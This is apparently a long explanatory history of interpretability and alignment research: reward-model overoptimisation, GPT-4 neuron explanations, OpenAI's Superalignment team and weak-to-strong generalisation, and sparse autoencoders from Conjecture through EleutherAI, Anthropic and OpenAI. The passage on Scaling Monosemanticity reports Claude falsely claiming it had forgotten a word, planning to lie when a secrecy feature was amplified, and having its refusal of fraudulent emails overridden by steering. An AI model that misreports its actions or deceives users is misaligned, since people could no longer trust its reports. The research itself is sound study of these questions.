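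Gao and his co-authors had found the effect of data harder to describe than the effect of model size. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026) gives a formula for it. Performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy. Moving further from that policy helps only until *K* reaches about log *M*, and more comparisons raise that limit very slowly. If one ignores the constants, doubling the performance possible with 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges. The 2024 study had also used a model's preferences, those of GPT-4, instead of human ones.

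### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

Gao's next project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 to work out what the neurons in a smaller model do. Researchers usually do this by reading the texts that activate each neuron, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of them.

The team applied a three-step method to every neuron. First, as *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes, GPT-4 receives some text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then gets the explanation without the activations and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token of a text. Finally, the software compares the predicted activations with the real ones, and a perfect match scores 1. An explanation such as "words that introduce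 a comparison" would score well if the neuron responded to those words and little else.

The team explained all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. According to OpenAI's own summary, just over 1,000 explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the neurons that GPT-4 explained well were not very interesting. Scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation, or when a more capable model wrote the explanation, but human explanations were still better. The method also did worse on larger models, which are the ones safety researchers most need to understand.

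A high score means that an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, but this may be only a correlation that fails on unusual text. The score does not measure how the neuron affects the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops could help the network predict a capital letter or count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more strictly. It checked whether a neuron responded to every text that mentioned the supposed concept and to no others. It also tested, by intervening on neurons, whether the network used them to represent that concept. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect. This is a serious objection to using the explanations as they stand, although the original team had acknowledged most of the underlying weaknesses.

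According to the paper's list of contributions, Nick Cammarata had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring. Gao and Jeff Wu built the core internal software for interpretability. Gao was also the first to notice that the explanations were too broad, and he investigated negative results with Dan Mossing.

He came up with direction finding, the search for combinations of neurons that are easier to explain than any single neuron, and ran all the experiments on it himself. Sparse autoencoders, which he later trained on GPT-4, are another way to find such combinations.

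### A team for superhuman AI

OpenAI considered the neuron project a step towards automating alignment research, and two months later it gave a team that goal. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published on 5 July, named Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as the leaders. They gave themselves four years to solve the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said most of the existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

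Reinforcement learning from human feedback works only if humans can tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody could check a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman system. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for controlling such a system. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a vast amount of computing power. To align this first researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, and would study how models apply what they learn from human supervision to tasks that people cannot supervise. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the models. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

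OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), appeared that December. It studied small models supervising large ones because nobody could yet experiment on humans supervising superhuman AI. Gao was one of ten primary authors, so it is hard to credit him with any particular part.

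They trained a small model on a task with correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best it could do. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

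If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 72%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copied its supervisor would get 0.

There is no obvious reason why the student should do better than its teacher. Burns and his co-authors hoped that a large model already understands many tasks from pretraining, so that the labels only need to show it which task to do. Gao's 2021 essay had suggested much the same approach, training a model on an imperfect reward and relying on the concepts it already had. The idea also had other sources. They cite theoretical work on drawing out what a model knows, and Burns himself had published on finding such knowledge without labels.

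The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size and almost nothing when the supervisor was one of the smallest. When predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, as a reward model does, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

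Simple changes to the training helped in some cases. One was an additional loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the added loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. Chess results improved when training was done in several steps, with each model labelling data for the next larger one, but this did not help with reward models.

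Burns and colleagues also looked for signs that students were copying their supervisors' mistakes. With unlimited data, a student trained only to match the labels should eventually learn every error in them. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the team saw accuracy rise and then drop, sometimes well before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have helped, but finding the peak required the correct answers, which the team called "cheating" in its paper. Surprisingly, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for the concern about copying. It proves bounds on the student's errors and concludes that a good result needs a reasonably accurate supervisor and a student that does not train for too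 long.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why using GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4 may still be easier than using humans to supervise superhuman AI. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, and so at reproducing human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 was not specifically trained to imitate GPT-2. Pretraining text also contains many human-level answers to the test tasks, but no superhuman ones. The paper partly addresses the second concern with an image experiment, in which a weak classifier improved a stronger model that had been pretrained without labels.

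The poor result on reward models matters most because reward modelling is the task closest to how companies align their products. The team measured only how often a reward model agreed with human preferences. They left for future work whether a reward model trained this way would stay reliable when optimised against, which was the subject of Gao's 2022 paper.

### How the team ended

The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned two days later. The company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI described this as folding the researchers into its wider research arm.

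Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites six anonymous people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Five of them said that access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said that access had been a problem from the start.

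The promise was vague, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. If most of the promised share was due in the fourth year, so little in the first would not have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team before the rest came due.

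Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and replied that safety work needed close contact with the models under development. They wanted more rigorous testing and less theorising about future systems. There is a case for that, but the weak-to-strong paper was already an attempt to turn a theoretical problem into experiments on existing models. Leike continued the programme at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that Leike had joined the company within weeks and that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research.

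### What OpenAI already knew how to do

Gao's projects at OpenAI each compare models of many sizes and depend on a carefully defined score. This approach seems to fit his EleutherAI background, but OpenAI was already using it before he arrived. Its 2020 paper on scaling laws fitted curves over model size, data and compute. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes a trend OpenAI published that year, which ran from a small prototype to GPT-4 across a ten-billion-fold increase in computation.

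The overoptimisation paper relied even more on earlier work at OpenAI. Its gold model, prompts and training setup came from InstructGPT, and its KL formula for best-of-*n* came from an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text. John Schulman was the lead author of the paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it used, and Jacob Hilton had worked on the project that supplied its estimator for best-of-*n* scores. Gao and his co-authors thanked Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, and Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, co-authors of GPT-NeoX-20B. Gao had also thanked "Kyle and Laria" in his 2021 essay, so he had evidently kept in touch with people from EleutherAI.

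These projects required very little of EleutherAI's cluster engineering, since the teams started from models that OpenAI had already pretrained. Gao's work on evaluation is a closer match. The overoptimisation paper examines when a reward model's score becomes misleading, a question Gao had raised publicly in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. EleutherAI had asked a similar question about benchmark scores.

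EleutherAI would have struggled to do most of this research itself. It lacked the InstructGPT reward model and the human preference data from ChatGPT, and only OpenAI could train student models from the GPT-4 family.

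## How did work on sparse autoencoders pass from a Discord channel to Anthropic?

Hoagy Cunningham moved from a project on EleutherAI's Discord server to Anthropic's interpretability team, but the method he had been working on reached Anthropic before he did. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had already reproduced its first results by the beginning of June 2023, the month in which Cunningham opened his thread on the server. Those results came from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, published as a forum post in December 2022. Conjecture was Leahy and Black's company, so EleutherAI alumni had a part in this history before the Discord thread began.

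### One neuron, several meanings

Sparse autoencoders address polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it activate.

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network stores each concept as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mixture of neurons, and stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles, though concepts stored this way interfere with one another.

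A small example shows when superposition works despite that drawback. Three concepts can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, the network multiplies the activation by that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the two errors. If the first two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

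Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that very small networks learn to store sparse concepts this way. They suggested building models without superposition, extracting the directions from ordinary models afterwards, or combining the two.

Bricken and colleagues spent a good deal of time on the first approach but gave it up because training can favor neurons with more than one meaning even without superposition. Suppose a model with no superposition has a single neuron that is either on or off, and that four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or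 about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron with two meanings.

### How the autoencoder finds directions

That left extraction. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations that they have recorded from a finished language model. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a very simple version. The first half, the encoder, takes a list of activations *x* and computes

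c = ReLU(Mx + b).

The matrix *M* has one row for each latent, or dictionary item, and each row is a direction. The encoder measures how far *x* points in each direction, adds a learned offset from *b*, and sets negative results to zero. What remains is *c*, the list of latent activations. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction *f* by its latent activation and adds up the results to get an approximation of *x*:

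x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Training adjusts *M* and *b* to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the sum of the latent activations, weighted by α. The penalty usually leads the autoencoder to rebuild each activation from a few latents that fit well, when it could otherwise use a little of every latent. The rows of *M* have a fixed length of 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latent activations smaller, without becoming any sparser.

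The penalty also has an unwanted effect called shrinkage, in which the autoencoder finds the right concept but understates how strongly it is present. A reader of Conjecture's report gave an example. If one latent has to reproduce the number 2 and α is 1, the loss is (2 − *c*)² + *c*, which is lowest at *c* = 1.5 instead of 2.

### From Conjecture to the server

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote the Conjecture report. They began with artificial data because nobody knows which directions a real network uses. They chose twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and mixed a few at a time to make fake activations. Then they trained autoencoders on these activations. To check whether the dictionary contained the original directions, they measured each one's cosine similarity to the closest dictionary item (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and averaged the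 results.

The autoencoder recovered the directions almost perfectly, which slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it might find a different set that rebuilt the data just as well. They did not need to know the number of directions in advance, because dictionaries up to eight times too large still worked. The sparsity penalty had to be about right, but the highest value that worked was nearly ten times the lowest.

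Results from a real language model were much less clear. The team trained a small model on the Wikipedia part of the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, and found that autoencoders of different sizes learned rather different dictionaries. Sharkey later suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. The team also warned in the report that, for the largest language models, extracting the directions might take more compute than training the model had.

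Sharkey and his co-authors published these incomplete results so that others could start using the method immediately, but they did not release their code. Sharkey later said that Conjecture's policy at the time was to put out quick, rough results and to value impact over rigour. Bricken and Black were among those who had commented on a draft. Their report also cites a 2022 paper of Bricken's on how another kind of autoencoder learns sparse features.

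On 2 June 2023, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* supplied the missing code for the artificial-data experiment. The post also mentions Bricken's own replication at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credit early replications to Cunningham and Logan Smith, who also publishes as Logan Riggs, and to Robert Huben. The June post announced further work in the lead-up to SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Sharkey, who had by then left Conjecture for Apollo Research, a safety organisation, supervised the project that became the September paper, whose fifth author was Aidan Ewart.

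### What the paper found

Cunningham and his co-authors tested the method on two of EleutherAI's Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mostly studied the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The smaller model's residual stream has 512 dimensions, and the main comparison used dictionaries with twice that many latents.

To measure how interpretable a latent was, they borrowed the scoring method that Gao and others at OpenAI had applied to neurons, but had the cheaper GPT-3.5 predict the activations. They tested each explanation on ten short pieces of text, five that activated the latent strongly and five chosen at random, and used the correlation between predicted and real activations as the score. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five latents in one layer's dictionary, in whatever order they happened to come:

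| GPT-4's explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and to a lesser extent names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

These scores are modest, averaging about 0.31, but the alternatives did worse. The team compared 150 latents per layer with the same number of individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers, but by layer 4 they were only about as good as ICA, and in the last layer they were hardly better than anything else. The comparison was also a little unfair to ICA, which the team gave less data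 because it ran so slowly.

To find out whether the model actually uses what the latents represent, the team turned to a task that other researchers had already taken apart, in which a model has to complete a text such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The right answer is Bob. They ran the larger Pythia model on a version with Vanessa in place of Bob and recorded the latent activations, *c*′. Then they ran it on the original text and, partway through, changed a chosen set of latents to their recorded values:

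x′ = x + the sum of (c′ⱼ − cⱼ)fⱼ over the chosen latents.

If these latents encode the name, the model should now answer as it did for Vanessa. The team changed one more latent at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version, averaged over 50 examples. They needed fewer and smaller changes than when they edited PCA directions. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity made the difference. Even changing every latent did not fully reproduce the Vanessa predictions, because the dictionary leaves out some of the information in the activations.

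The paper's weakest point is how much information the autoencoder loses. When the team replaced one layer's activations in the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The method also worked poorly on the feed-forward layers, where many latents were dead, meaning they never activated on any text. Cunningham and his co-authors also noticed that accuracy fell smoothly as they increased the penalty, with no obvious best setting. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct dictionary.

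### Whose project was it?

EleutherAI lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among the papers on its website. When Stella Biderman cited it in an online discussion as EleutherAI research, she surprised another participant, who had thought that people at Apollo did most of the work and that EleutherAI had only supplied computing power, much as OpenAI had supplied credits for GPT-4. Biderman replied that Cunningham had opened a thread in the Discord server's community projects channel in June and that the work had moved there. Three of the five authors then chose to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which it allows for any volunteer project it organises.

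The affiliations listed in the paper support Biderman's account. Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs listed EleutherAI, and only Sharkey listed Apollo. But Cunningham also listed MATS, and he acknowledged that the programme had greatly helped him. "Migrated" is also accurate, because the idea came from Conjecture and the project had connections with Sharkey and MATS that did not come through the Discord server.

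The computing power, which EleutherAI got from its old supplier CoreWeave, was probably not decisive, because training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single GPU. The work didn't require the skills that had produced GPT-NeoX-20B, and none of the five authors had worked on that model. EleutherAI's larger contribution was Pythia and the Pile, which it had already made available to everyone. Pythia gave the team models whose activations they could read, and the Pile gave them the text to run through those models.

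Through the server, the authors also discussed their experiments with Nora Belrose of EleutherAI and several members of OpenAI's neuron-explanation team. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Gao gave feedback on drafts, as did Adam Jermyn, who was on the Anthropic team working on the same problem. According to Biderman, the project had its own channel after the paper came out, and more than half a dozen people were working with Cunningham on two further ideas. *Sparse Autoencoders Future Work*, a post from that September, puts the time spent on the research at four months. EleutherAI thus gave the project a place to work and useful feedback as well as computing power, but it did not supply the idea.

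### Anthropic gets there separately

*Towards Monosemanticity* came out on 4 October 2023, within weeks of the paper from Cunningham's team. Bricken and colleagues called that team's work a parallel investigation with very similar themes. They credited Sharkey's group for focusing on sparse autoencoders, which had been only one of several approaches Anthropic was trying. According to their list of contributions, Bricken was the first at Anthropic to build a sparse autoencoder and argue for the approach.

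*Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a post by a co-author of the September paper, gives much the same history. Both teams had followed Sharkey's report, though the author did not know how directly Anthropic had followed it, and both were pleased to find someone else working on the same approach. Jermyn had seen a draft, so the teams were not completely isolated from each other, but nothing suggests that Anthropic learned the method from the Discord project.

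The two teams' experiments complemented each other, though they had not planned it. Cunningham's group studied small but real language models and trained its autoencoders on 5 to 50 million activations. Anthropic trained a one-layer model, simple enough that researchers could calculate each latent's effect on the output almost directly, and used 8 billion activations. Bricken and colleagues found that latents became noticeably sharper with more data. They also periodically reset dead latents during training, which Cunningham's group had not done.

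Anthropic's dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Switching it off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it at its highest value made the model continue a list of numbers in Arabic script. No single neuron was equivalent to it, and the closest match responded to a mixture of foreign languages. The team also trained a second model from a different random start and found an almost identical latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the first. This is better evidence than any explanation score that the latent is a real property of such models, although Bricken and colleagues chose their examples because they were easy to test.

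EleutherAI did contribute to this research, since Anthropic trained its one-layer model on EleutherAI's Pile. Yifan Wu had brought it in so that the team would be using a standard public dataset. Bricken and colleagues also cited the September paper's work on Pythia as a reason to think that their one-layer result would hold for ordinary models. A finding from the Discord project evidently did reach Anthropic, in print, and made the next step look more worthwhile.

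That step would require a very large autoencoder. For a layer of 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large, the encoder and decoder would need about 20 billion parameters in total, as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. Bricken and colleagues expected much of interpretability to now depend on engineering at scale, and pointed out that frontier labs were good at it.

### Up to Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which reported on three autoencoders trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized commercial model at the time.

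| | September 2023 | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Cunningham and others | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Model studied | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream, middle layer |
| Number of latents | 1,024 in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million |

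At this size, finding good settings by trial and error would have taken too much compute, so the team fitted scaling laws to smaller runs. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues found the best split between the two for a given amount of compute, and the resulting loss fell along a power law as compute increased. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these trends to choose settings for the largest runs.

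Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of latents were dead, meaning they did nothing, in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had nearly 12 million working latents out of 34 million, only about four times as many as the middle one, despite being eight times the size.

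Some of the working latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the team had trained the autoencoders on text alone. Another responded both to insecure code and to general discussion of security flaws. Others corresponded to deception, flattery, bias and the pursuit of power, and these attracted the most interest because of what they might mean for safety.

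Templeton and her co-authors tested whether such latents affect behaviour by fixing them at chosen values while Claude answered. In one experiment, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude could not do this, but normally claimed that it had. A latent for inner conflict was active just before the answer. When the team held it at twice its normal maximum, Claude repeated the word and admitted that it could not forget it. A latent for openness and honesty had the same effect. Turning up a latent for secrecy made Claude plan to lie to the user, and turning up one for fraudulent emails strongly enough overcame Claude's training to refuse requests for them.

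The experiments show that the latents have some of the effects their names suggest. They do not show that Claude is deceptive. A model trained on many novels can be expected to have a concept of betrayal, and the paper warns against reading too much into the mere existence of a latent for deception.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose team had used the method since 2023, questioned how well the names given to latents describe them. When the Golden Gate Bridge latent is strongly active, it is nearly always responding to the bridge. But judging by eye from Anthropic's graph, the researcher estimated that less than 10% of all its activations were responses to the bridge. The rest were to other things, such as another bridge or tourist attraction. The researcher also doubted that anyone could choose a concept in advance and count on finding a latent for it.

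Templeton and her colleagues more or less agreed with the Conjecture report's warning about completeness. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they had studied. With existing methods, finding them all would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

They had two worries that more computing power would not fix. A model may spread a concept over several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of it. Nobody can directly measure whether a dictionary is right, either. Training optimizes for accuracy and sparsity, which are easy to calculate but are only proxies for the researchers' goal of understanding what the model is doing.

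### What Cunningham brought with him

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists Cunningham eleventh of 26 authors and marks Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly as its core contributors. *Towards Monosemanticity* does not list him, and his own paper from September 2023 gives no Anthropic affiliation, so he probably joined between that autumn and the following spring. Anthropic (2024) reported that it had hired ten people for interpretability during 2023 and that the team then had 17 members. Cunningham's research was an obvious qualification for one of these jobs, but the only evidence that it led to his hiring is its subject and the timing.

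His influence is hard to find in the autoencoder's design. The critic thought the design almost identical to what both teams had been using eight months earlier, and where the teams had differed, Anthropic mostly kept its own version. Cunningham's group had used the same directions in the encoder and the decoder, while Anthropic learned them separately in both 2023 and 2024. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated Anthropic's first experiment, had found that the two sets of directions differ considerably, which supports learning them separately.

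The move from the feed-forward layer to the residual stream is a better candidate, because Cunningham's group had already shown that the method worked there. But Anthropic had its own reasons for the move. The residual stream is smaller, so studying it takes less compute, and it combines the output of all earlier layers, which helps with concepts spread across them.

Cunningham's experience was more distinctive in evaluation. According to Bricken and colleagues, he applied OpenAI's scoring method to sparse autoencoders in July 2023. A year later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) included a note by Jack Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly on how to evaluate the interpretability of dictionaries. He had worked on the same problem with the Discord group, and Anthropic had repeatedly called it unsolved. In this case, he does seem to have brought the skill with him to Anthropic.

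In *The Next Five Hurdles*, Olah named the paper by Cunningham's team, both of Anthropic's papers, and one by Gao's team at OpenAI as the main progress on superposition. A copy of *Scaling Monosemanticity* from May 2026 still lists Cunningham as an author, but that reflects his work in 2024 and doesn't show what his job is now.

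## How did OpenAI train a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4?

Leo Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI first used small autoencoders to work out how the best settings changed with size, then started the large run. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes training a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, using 40 billion tokens of text. The paper came out on 6 June, a few weeks after Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The project belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had just disbanded.

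Gao's team mostly contributed a cleaner way to train sparse autoencoders and better ways to evaluate them. The size of their autoencoder was a lesser achievement, because Anthropic had already trained one twice as large.

### Why the usual penalty distorts the result

An ordinary sparse autoencoder pays a penalty on the sum of its latent activations, and this causes shrinkage. Suppose it needs a single latent, whose true size is 2, and the penalty has a weight of 0.4. Training then minimises

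(2 − f)² + 0.4f.

The slope of this expression is −2(2 − f) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. The shortfall is always half the penalty weight, so weak concepts lose the largest share of their size. A latent with a true size of 0.5 loses 40% of it, and one below 0.2 is set to zero.

Researchers want few active latents rather than small activations. The number of active latents, called L0, changes in jumps, so the optimiser has no slope to follow. The sum of the activations, called L1, is a convenient but imperfect substitute. One latent with a value of 4 has the same sum as four latents with a value of 1 each, although the first case is much sparser.

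Gao and his co-authors dropped the penalty and fixed the count instead. Their encoder calculates a value for every latent, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b)).

Here *x* is the language model's activation, *W* holds the encoder's weights, *b* is a learned offset and *z* is the list of latent activations. If four latents have values of 2.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and *k* is 2, the decoder uses only the first two. Training minimises only the reconstruction error, so in the earlier example it minimises (2 − *f*)², which gives *f* = 2 exactly. Researchers also don't have to search for a penalty weight that produces the desired sparsity. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed *k*-sparse autoencoders in 2013, and Gabriel Goh, one of Gao's co-authors, suggested using them here.

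Tom Dupré la Tour tested whether TopK had removed the shrinkage. He took trained autoencoders, kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed, and calculated which latent sizes would have reproduced the activations best. In the ordinary autoencoders the sizes tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down. In the TopK ones they changed less, with no consistent tendency to rise or fall. Correcting the sizes closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so TopK must also have led to better directions or a better choice of latents.

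The closest competitor to TopK was Google DeepMind's gated autoencoder, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how active it is. With 32,768 latents, TopK did about as well as the gated version, and both clearly beat the ordinary design. TopK's lead over the ordinary design grew with the size of the dictionary.

Anthropic soon repeated the comparison on its own models and got much the same result, even though its researchers had spent far longer tuning their ordinary autoencoders. They also scored 100 latents by hand, without knowing which method had produced each one, and found no clear difference in interpretability. The hand scoring matters because Anthropic had earlier tried another penalty that improved the numbers but made the latents harder to understand.

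The replication also found a side effect, which was that more latents were active unusually often. With *k* set to 50, 261 latents were active on more than 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in an ordinary autoencoder that used 38 latents per token on average. With *k* set to 100, dozens were active on more than 10% of tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of most of them. They concluded that keeping *k* low was best.

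### Latents that never activate

TopK alone does not solve the problem of dead latents. A latent that never makes the top *k* has no effect on the reconstruction, so training doesn't adjust it and it stays dead. In one test on GPT-2 with 2 million latents, up to 90% died when the team took no countermeasures. The computer still has to calculate a value for every dead latent on each input.

Two changes solved most of the problem. The first was to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. This probably helps because each latent is then useful from the first step. If the two directions are unrelated, an active latent adds the wrong direction, and early training may stop it from activating.

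Unlike Cunningham's group, Gao's team let the two directions diverge during training. Researchers at Anthropic published the same technique at about the same time.

The second change was an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, that gives dead latents something to do. The software marks a latent as dead once it has been inactive for about 10 million tokens. It then takes the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reproduce,

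e = x − x̂,

and has the most promising dead latents, typically 512 of them, produce an estimate ê of that remainder. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32)‖e − ê‖².

Training therefore adjusts a dead latent towards whatever the dictionary is missing, until it has a chance of entering the top *k*. This adds about 10% to the compute needed for training. AuxK is a variant of an Anthropic method called ghost grads, and it occasionally produced an invalid number in large runs. The team set the auxiliary loss to zero whenever that happened, because a single invalid number can spread through the weights and ruin the run.

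Only 7% of the latents in the GPT-4 autoencoder were dead, which left about 15 million in use. By the same criterion, Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million had about 12 million in use. The two teams studied different models at different depths, but Gao's team evidently wasted far less of its computing power on dead latents.

### An autoencoder larger than GPT-NeoX-20B

The autoencoder has only two layers, but they are enormous. Each latent needs one weight per dimension of the activation in the encoder and another in the decoder. GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has activations with 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 16 million latents would need

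2 × 16,000,000 × 768 ≈ 25 billion weights,

or more than the whole of GPT-NeoX-20B. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter during training, they would take up nearly 400 GB. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, but it is presumably much greater than 768, and the real autoencoder must have been larger in proportion.

Gao and his colleagues used tensor and data parallelism, two of the three methods that EleutherAI had combined to train its model. They split the autoencoder into 512 shards, each with roughly 32,000 latents, and had different groups of GPUs work on different text. The third method, pipeline parallelism, is no use for a network with only two layers. FSDP, which spreads a model's weights over many GPUs and collects them one layer at a time, was unsuitable for the same reason.

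TopK makes sharding harder because the *k* largest latents may be on any shard. Ranking the latents within each shard doesn't show which are among the largest overall, so the shards have to exchange their leading candidates before the decoder can start. The team reduced this traffic by limiting the number of candidates from each shard. It also raised the batch size to 131,072 tokens, compared with 2,048 or 4,096 in earlier projects, so that the GPUs did more calculation for each exchange. If the GPT-4 run used the same batch size, 40 billion tokens amount to about 305,000 training steps.

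Most of the calculation is unnecessary if only a few latents out of 16 million are active. Gao wrote kernels, small programs that run directly on a GPU, to skip the inactive latents. Each training step involves six large operations, three for the encoder and three for the decoder. The encoder still has to calculate every latent to find the largest, but the other five operations only involve the active ones. In theory this makes training up to six times faster, though at the largest sizes a simple implementation could in practice be ten times slower than the team's.

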